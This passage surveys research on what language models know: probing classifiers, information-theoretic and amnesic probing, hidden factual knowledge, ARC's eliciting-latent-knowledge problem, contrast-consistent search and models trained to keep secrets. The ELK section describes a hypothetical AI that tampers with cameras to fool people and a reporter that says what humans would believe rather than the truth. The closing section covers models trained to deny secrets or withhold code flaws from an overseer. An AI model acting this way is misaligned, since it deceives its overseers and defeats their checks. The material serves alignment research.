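Hewitt and Liang's results favour simple classifiers. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite, that researchers should always use the most accurate classifier they can build. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the internal state R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

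I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal predictor that sees it. H_q(T | R) is the average error, on the same scale, of an actual classifier q. No classifier can beat the ideal predictor, so each one gives a lower bound on the state's information about the label, and the best classifier gives the highest bound. On this view, the choice between saying that the state encodes the structure and saying that the classifier learned the task is a "false dichotomy".

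The mathematics is sound, but Pimentel and colleagues also prove that, by this measure, BERT's states contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. This is because BERT computes its states from the sentence by a fixed rule, and two different sentences will practically never produce the same states. BERT therefore adds no information to its input, and Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a better definition of how easy information is to extract.

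The problem is worse for facts. Anyone with a list of birthplaces can look up Dante's from his name, and a powerful classifier trained on such a list could "find" Florence in any state that identifies Dante. Mutual information therefore can't show whether the model or the classifier supplied the fact, so Hewitt and Liang's question still needs an answer.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures ease of extraction directly. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the internal states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. If a classifier gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.15 at p = 0.9. Bob needs the classifier too, so the total must include the bits needed to convey it. In one version of the method, Alice sends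 a small first block of labels without a classifier. She and Bob each train the same classifier on those labels, use it to encode the next, larger block, then retrain, and so on. If the states have a clear pattern, the classifier learns it early and the message is short. A classifier that memorises words needs many more examples, which makes the message longer.

Voita and Titov used Hewitt and Liang's ELMo data and a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Message lengths are in thousands of bits.

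| ELMo states | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Message, real labels | Message, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, before the first layer | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the classifier is more accurate with random labels than with real ones, but the real labels need a much shorter message. Message length therefore separates the two tasks without a search for a suitably small classifier. The real labels also take fewer bits to encode from the first layer than from the second, which suggests that parts of speech are easier to extract from the first. Selectivity favours the second layer instead, because it also depends on how hard the random labels are to learn.

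### Encoded information and used information

A model may encode a property without using it. Researchers train the probing classifier after the model has finished learning, so the classifier's success doesn't show how the model makes its predictions. Belinkov describes an experiment he ran with Ravichander and Hovy. They trained models on data where a linguistic property was the same in every example, which made it useless for the models' task. A probing classifier could still learn to predict the property from the models' internal states.

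*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a model uses a property by removing it from the model's internal states. To remove part of speech, for example, the researchers train a linear classifier to predict it from the states, then remove the components the classifier relies on. They repeat this with new classifiers trained on what remains. They then feed the altered states to the layer that predicts words and measure how much the predictions change. If the model relied on part of speech, its predictions should get worse. The researchers found that removing a property that classifiers could predict accurately did not reliably have a large effect, so a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to what a model uses.

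Models may still use what classifiers find. Belinkov also describes work by Giulianelli and colleagues (2018), who used a classifier for singular and plural subjects to adjust a language model's states. The adjustment made the model better at sentences that test subject-verb agreement. Removal can also mislead if it is incomplete. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction from the states does not test whether a model needs the property. Amnesic probing partly guards against this by training new classifiers after each removal, though linear classifiers can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

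### Facts that a model stores but does not state

Most of this work concerned grammar. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used a probing classifier on facts to test whether models store more than they express. They aim to measure the gap between encoded and used information.

"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" defines knowledge as ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. For each question, it pairs every correct candidate answer with every incorrect one and calculates K, the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if the correct answer scores higher in every pair and 0 otherwise. Scores can come from the model's output probabilities (external knowledge) or its internal states (internal knowledge). A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if its average K is significantly higher with an internal score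 than with any external one.

The next table shows their example, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", for the model Gemma 2 9B. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Candidate answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct when asked | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
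| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

By this definition, Gemma's internal knowledge of the fact is perfect. However, the classifier's score estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and both correct answers score below one half. If one half were the cutoff for accepting an answer, the classifier would reject every candidate. K measures whether right answers score higher than wrong ones based on the model's internal states, which is weaker than what people usually mean by knowing.

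In the full study, Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct answer if the model hadn't produced it, and had another language model grade the candidates. They trained a linear classifier on one correct and one incorrect answer from the model to each of 2,000 other questions, nearly all of which the model could answer. Using questions the model could answer matters because a classifier trained on a mixture of known and unknown facts might learn to detect whether the model knows the answer, not which answer is right.

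The classifier beat the best of three external scores for every model and every relation. Its K was 40% higher on average (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). The best external score always came from asking the model whether a given answer was correct, so the models could recognise answers that they were unlikely to produce. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the reference answer above every wrong one, although the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required that the model never produced another correct version of the answer.

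Picking the answer the classifier ranked highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the samples.

Gekhman and colleagues took several precautions against the problems found in LAMA. They chose relations whose answers are hard to guess, dropped questions that contain the answer, and removed overlaps between the training and test facts. For marriages, they made sure that no person asked about in one set was an answer in the other. These steps make it unlikely that the classifier itself had learned the tested facts. But the researchers report neither a control task with random labels nor a baseline that sees only the text of the answers, so the classifier may have relied partly on how correct answers tend to look.

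*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows why such a baseline matters. When models wrote out conclusions to logic problems, a classifier given only ten surface features of the answers, such as length and format, matched or beat classifiers given the models' internal states. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot from the text alone.

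Villuri and colleagues also found that much apparently hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises, and it answered "yes" every time, although half did not follow. A probing classifier ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, and the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time. Those scores ranked the conclusions fairly well but favoured "yes" so strongly that the model never answered "no". Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with eight billion parameters, the classifier's advantage in ranking was less than one percentage point.

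This explanation doesn't directly apply to *Inside-Out*. A constant bias towards "yes" leaves the order of the candidates unchanged, and K depends only on the order. Gekhman and colleagues had already compared their classifier with the model's own correct-or-incorrect judgment, which is nearly the same measure as the yes–no difference. The subjects also differ, since Villuri and colleagues used artificial logic and maze problems. Their surface-feature baseline is the more serious challenge, and running it on the *Inside-Out* questions would show how much of the 40% gap remains.

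Wording may also account for some of the gap. The definition in *Inside-Out* averages over all paraphrases of a question, but the study used only one wording of each because of the cost. Calderon and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Inside-Out*, suggest that the right prompt or context might bring out knowledge that seems to be available only from internal states. Their experiments did not examine internal states, so they don't show how much of the hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out* a better question would recover.

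## How ARC's "latent knowledge" differs

In the experiments so far, the researchers already had the right answers. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report facts that it uses to make predictions but that people cannot check.

NLP researchers spoke of eliciting knowledge from language models before ARC did. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used the phrase in the subtitle of *AutoPrompt* to describe a search for prompts that score better, and Jiang and colleagues wrote of "the knowledge contained in" a model. Both meant facts learned from the training text that a badly worded prompt can miss. "Latent" adds that the fact is hidden from someone, but ARC's report does not specify from whom. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, take it to mean hidden from the person who asks, whether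 the model observes the fact directly or only infers it.

### The SmartVault

ARC's example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera, other sensors, and many moving parts that people don't know how to operate well, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out those actions. People judge some of the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system picks the actions whose predicted video the second model rates highest.

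Many possible action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has left with the real one. The predicted video would look fine, so people would approve it.

Christiano and colleagues say the predictor "knows" about the tampering because its forecast is right. If it ignored the tampering, it could not predict what the camera would show once the picture no longer matched the room. They have no formal definition of knowledge, only informal criteria. The question must be about something definite in the world, and the model must understand how people use the words in it. Some feature of the model's computation must also track the fact, and that tracking must improve the model's predictions.

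This last criterion is stricter than LAMA's definition of knowing or the standard for a successful probing classifier, since neither requires the model to use the fact. It is closer to the idea behind amnesic probing. However, Christiano and colleagues say they don't know how to test their criteria in an arbitrary case. They use the criteria to judge imaginary examples, where they can stipulate how the model works.

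### Two reporters that fit the same answers

ARC's simplest proposal for finding out what the predictor knows is to add a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. People can't label the hard cases, so they train the reporter on easy ones, where a weak AI system operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. The hope is that the reporter will also answer honestly when a stronger system does something people can't follow.

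To show how this can fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The people's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for every point in space, giving what is there. Training could then produce either of two reporters:

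- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the people's. It searches the points in space for the diamond, checks which of the people's options covers that location, and answers accordingly.
- The human simulator uses only the video and the actions. It works out what a person who saw them would believe and gives that as the answer.

The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

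| What happened | Human label in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly took it | No | No | No |
| A thief took it after clumsy tampering | No | No | No |
| A thief left a fake that nobody could detect | None | No | Yes |

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the labels. Both reporters match every label in the first three rows, so they have the same loss, and training on those labels doesn't favor the direct translator. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes. A system that relied on the human simulator would again have an incentive to tamper with the sensors whenever that could fool people.

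Better labels can rule out a reporter that simulates the observers, but not one that simulates a more thorough person. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, fools the other observers by exploiting one of a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of, and then labels the result. A reporter that simulates the observers gets the answer wrong, but one that simulates a person who checks all hundred weaknesses gets it right. That second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues also consider using AI assistants to improve the people's understanding, and they find a similar failure.

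ARC's researchers reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, even if that case may never arise. They do this because a method that works on today's systems might stop working, with little warning, soon after systems outsmart people. They also narrow the problem to questions with a clear right answer. Christiano nevertheless estimated about a 50% chance that some solution works even in the worst case.

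Friedl and colleagues have since proved a version of the argument. They call an answer honest if it is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, and they generalise the human simulator to an "evaluation simulator", which predicts whatever the evaluator would accept. If the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, a training strategy that does not favour any of the models that perform perfectly in training may produce the evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every fully capable model will be an evaluation simulator.

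The first result rules out certainty that training will work, but it doesn't establish how often training would go wrong. It also covers only strategies that depend on the model's behaviour, so it might not apply to a method that examines internal states. The proof assumes that the model and the people describe the world with the same variables. It therefore leaves out the problem of learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which ARC called the core difficulty when it announced the report.

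### Comparing the two senses

The related-work appendix in ARC's report places ELK within AI safety research. It credits researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with earlier work on "ontology identification", the problem of translating between an AI's picture of the world and a person's. It also lists work on sensor tampering and on AI systems that don't misrepresent reality. It does not discuss cloze tests or probing classifiers.

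The appendix comes closest to the NLP work in its discussion of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes its outputs. If a single neuron represented whether the diamond was in the room, people could read the answer from it. The problem is harder when "diamond" corresponds to a very complicated function of the internal states, because a reporter complex enough to compute that function could also "make up" the structure that people are looking for. Hewitt and Liang had raised the same doubt about powerful probing classifiers and could test for it with random labels, but ARC has no such test for a question whose answer nobody can check.

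| | Factual knowledge in NLP | ELK |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | A language model | Any model that learns to predict, such as one that forecasts video |
| Kind of fact | General facts, such as birthplaces | What is happening in one situation, such as camera tampering |
| Are the answers available? | Yes, in a knowledge base | Only where people can judge |
| Evidence of knowing | A right answer, or a classifier's success on internal states | The model's predictions depend on the fact |
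| Main obstacle | A poor question or an unreliable reading | A reporter that says what people would believe |
| Standard of success | Average accuracy on a test set | No clear failure even in the worst case |

The kind of model matters less than the other differences in the table. A language model could also know something that people can't check, and the next method applies ARC's aim to language models.

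### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, connect the two lines of research. They share ARC's aim of getting answers that people cannot evaluate, but they treat it as an empirical problem to work on with existing models, while ARC wants a solution for the worst case. Their tool is a probing classifier trained without labels. The name of the method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), and it works as follows:

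1. Write out each yes–no question twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the language model and save its internal states.
3. Subtract the average state of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" state, and do the same for the "No" texts. This makes it harder for the classifier to succeed by detecting the last word.
4. Train a linear classifier that gives each text a probability of being true.

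In place of right answers, the classifier has a loss based on two properties of truth. For each question, the loss is

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

Here x⁺ is the text ending in "Yes", x⁻ is the text ending in "No", and p is the probability the classifier gives each. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term is small when either probability is close to zero.

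Suppose the classifier gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.25, so the loss is 0.25. Without the second term, a classifier could get a loss of 0 by always giving 0.5 to both.

Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the classifier's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the direction that gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, so the evaluation used the labels slightly and no score could fall below 50%. They describe a way to settle the direction without labels but did not use it for the main results.

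They tested six models on ten datasets and left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, and a classifier trained with the correct answers averaged 83.7%. Ordinary prompting averaged 67.2% after calibration, which adjusts the cut-off so that the model gives each answer equally often. CCS's accuracy also varied about half as much as ordinary prompting's when the prompt was reworded.

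The four-point lead over prompting comes mostly from one model, T5, on which CCS scored 71.5% and prompting 58.8%. CCS did slightly worse than prompting on RoBERTa and led by 1.7 to 5.7 points on the other three. Many of the tasks also differed from LAMA's. They included judging whether a film review was positive and identifying a text's topic, so the model could often find the answer in the text it was given.

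The test closest to ARC's concern tried to make a model give a wrong answer while still knowing the right one. Burns and colleagues put several questions with wrong answers before the real question, so that a model that imitates its input would answer that one wrongly too. Most of the models were unaffected. On UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, the accuracy of prompting fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

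According to a footnote, the models behaved similarly when the added questions had correct answers, so the prefix may have confused UnifiedQA by being unusual rather than by leading it to imitate errors. CCS's accuracy held up with internal states from the part of UnifiedQA that reads the input, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% with states from the part that writes the answer.

### What the loss fails to pick out

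Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes–no feature of the questions can satisfy the loss used by Burns and colleagues, who had assumed that few features other than truth would. For example, a classifier could look only at whether the question has an even number of words. If it does, the classifier gives probability 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text; otherwise, it does the reverse. The loss is zero because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. The same construction works for any other yes–no feature.

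The proof shows that such classifiers exist. It doesn't show that training will find them, or that a linear classifier can compute them from a real model's states, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. In one experiment, they used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and after each review they randomly added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". CCS then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. When they ended each review with "Banana" or "Shed" instead, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many training runs learned to separate the two words perfectly.

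A classifier trained with labels did well in all the experiments, so the internal states still contained the information about the reviews. CCS had picked out whichever feature was most prominent in those states. A classifier that predicts Alice's view closely resembles ARC's human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the resemblance. The classifier may only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end of the text, without the model representing Alice's beliefs.

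The loss also seems to contribute little to the accuracy. Burns and colleagues had tried a simpler method, which takes the difference between each pair of states and splits the questions along the direction in which those differences vary most. This method doesn't use consistency, yet it scored 70.1%, barely below the 71.2% for CCS. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from writing each question out with both answers.

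Burns and colleagues presented their method as a first step towards "discovering what language models know, distinct from what they say". They acknowledged that in practice it finds a direction that gives high accuracy, and that it can work only if a model evaluates whether the text is true. Burns later suggested that a model would have only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet, and that each of those sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

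Labels are available only where people know the answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a later paper by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, reports a method without labels that is competitive with training on human labels. The paper tests the method on common misconceptions, checking solutions to maths problems, and judging how helpful a response is. People can answer these questions well enough to score the method, so the results don't show whether it would give the true answer rather than a widely shared human mistake.

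### Tests in which the experimenters know the answer

Burns and colleagues did not test models that lie, because they knew of no suitable set-up. Researchers have since built several, usually by choosing a secret and training a model to keep it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), the models give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts the internal states at each layer into word probabilities. In one model, the probability of the secret word "smile" peaked clearly around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it.

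Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared several ways of finding such secrets. They trained three kinds of model:

- One gives hints about a secret word that appears nowhere in its training examples or prompts.
- One follows an instruction written in code, without revealing what the instruction says.
- One gives advice suited to a user of a particular gender, but denies knowing the user's gender.

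A smaller language model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret using what each technique produced. The techniques that worked best in every setting used only the output of the model with the secret. They began its reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it finish the sentence. Techniques that read the model's internal states also helped, but less.

These models come closer to ARC's idea of knowing than LAMA does, since a model can't keep giving good hints about a word unless the word affects what it writes. But Cywiński and colleagues trained their models to deny the secret, and an auditor can get around the denial by writing the start of the reply. ARC's human simulator learns from honest labels, so it has no denial to get around, and it would presumably work out what a person believes no matter how its answer began. The auditor also knows what kind of secret to look for, and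 in the gender task there are only two options.

Two projects from 2026 remove some of these differences. Casademunt and colleagues study censored models, whose developers trained them to withhold certain information, so the withheld knowledge is real rather than implanted by the experimenters. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in which a model withholds what it knows about flaws in computer code. The experimenters know about the flaws, but a weaker overseer would usually miss them. Unlike tests that use a secret word, this one reproduces the gap in ability between the model and the person asking. However, the flaws come from public collections in which people had already identified them, whereas ARC's hardest cases involve knowledge that no person has.
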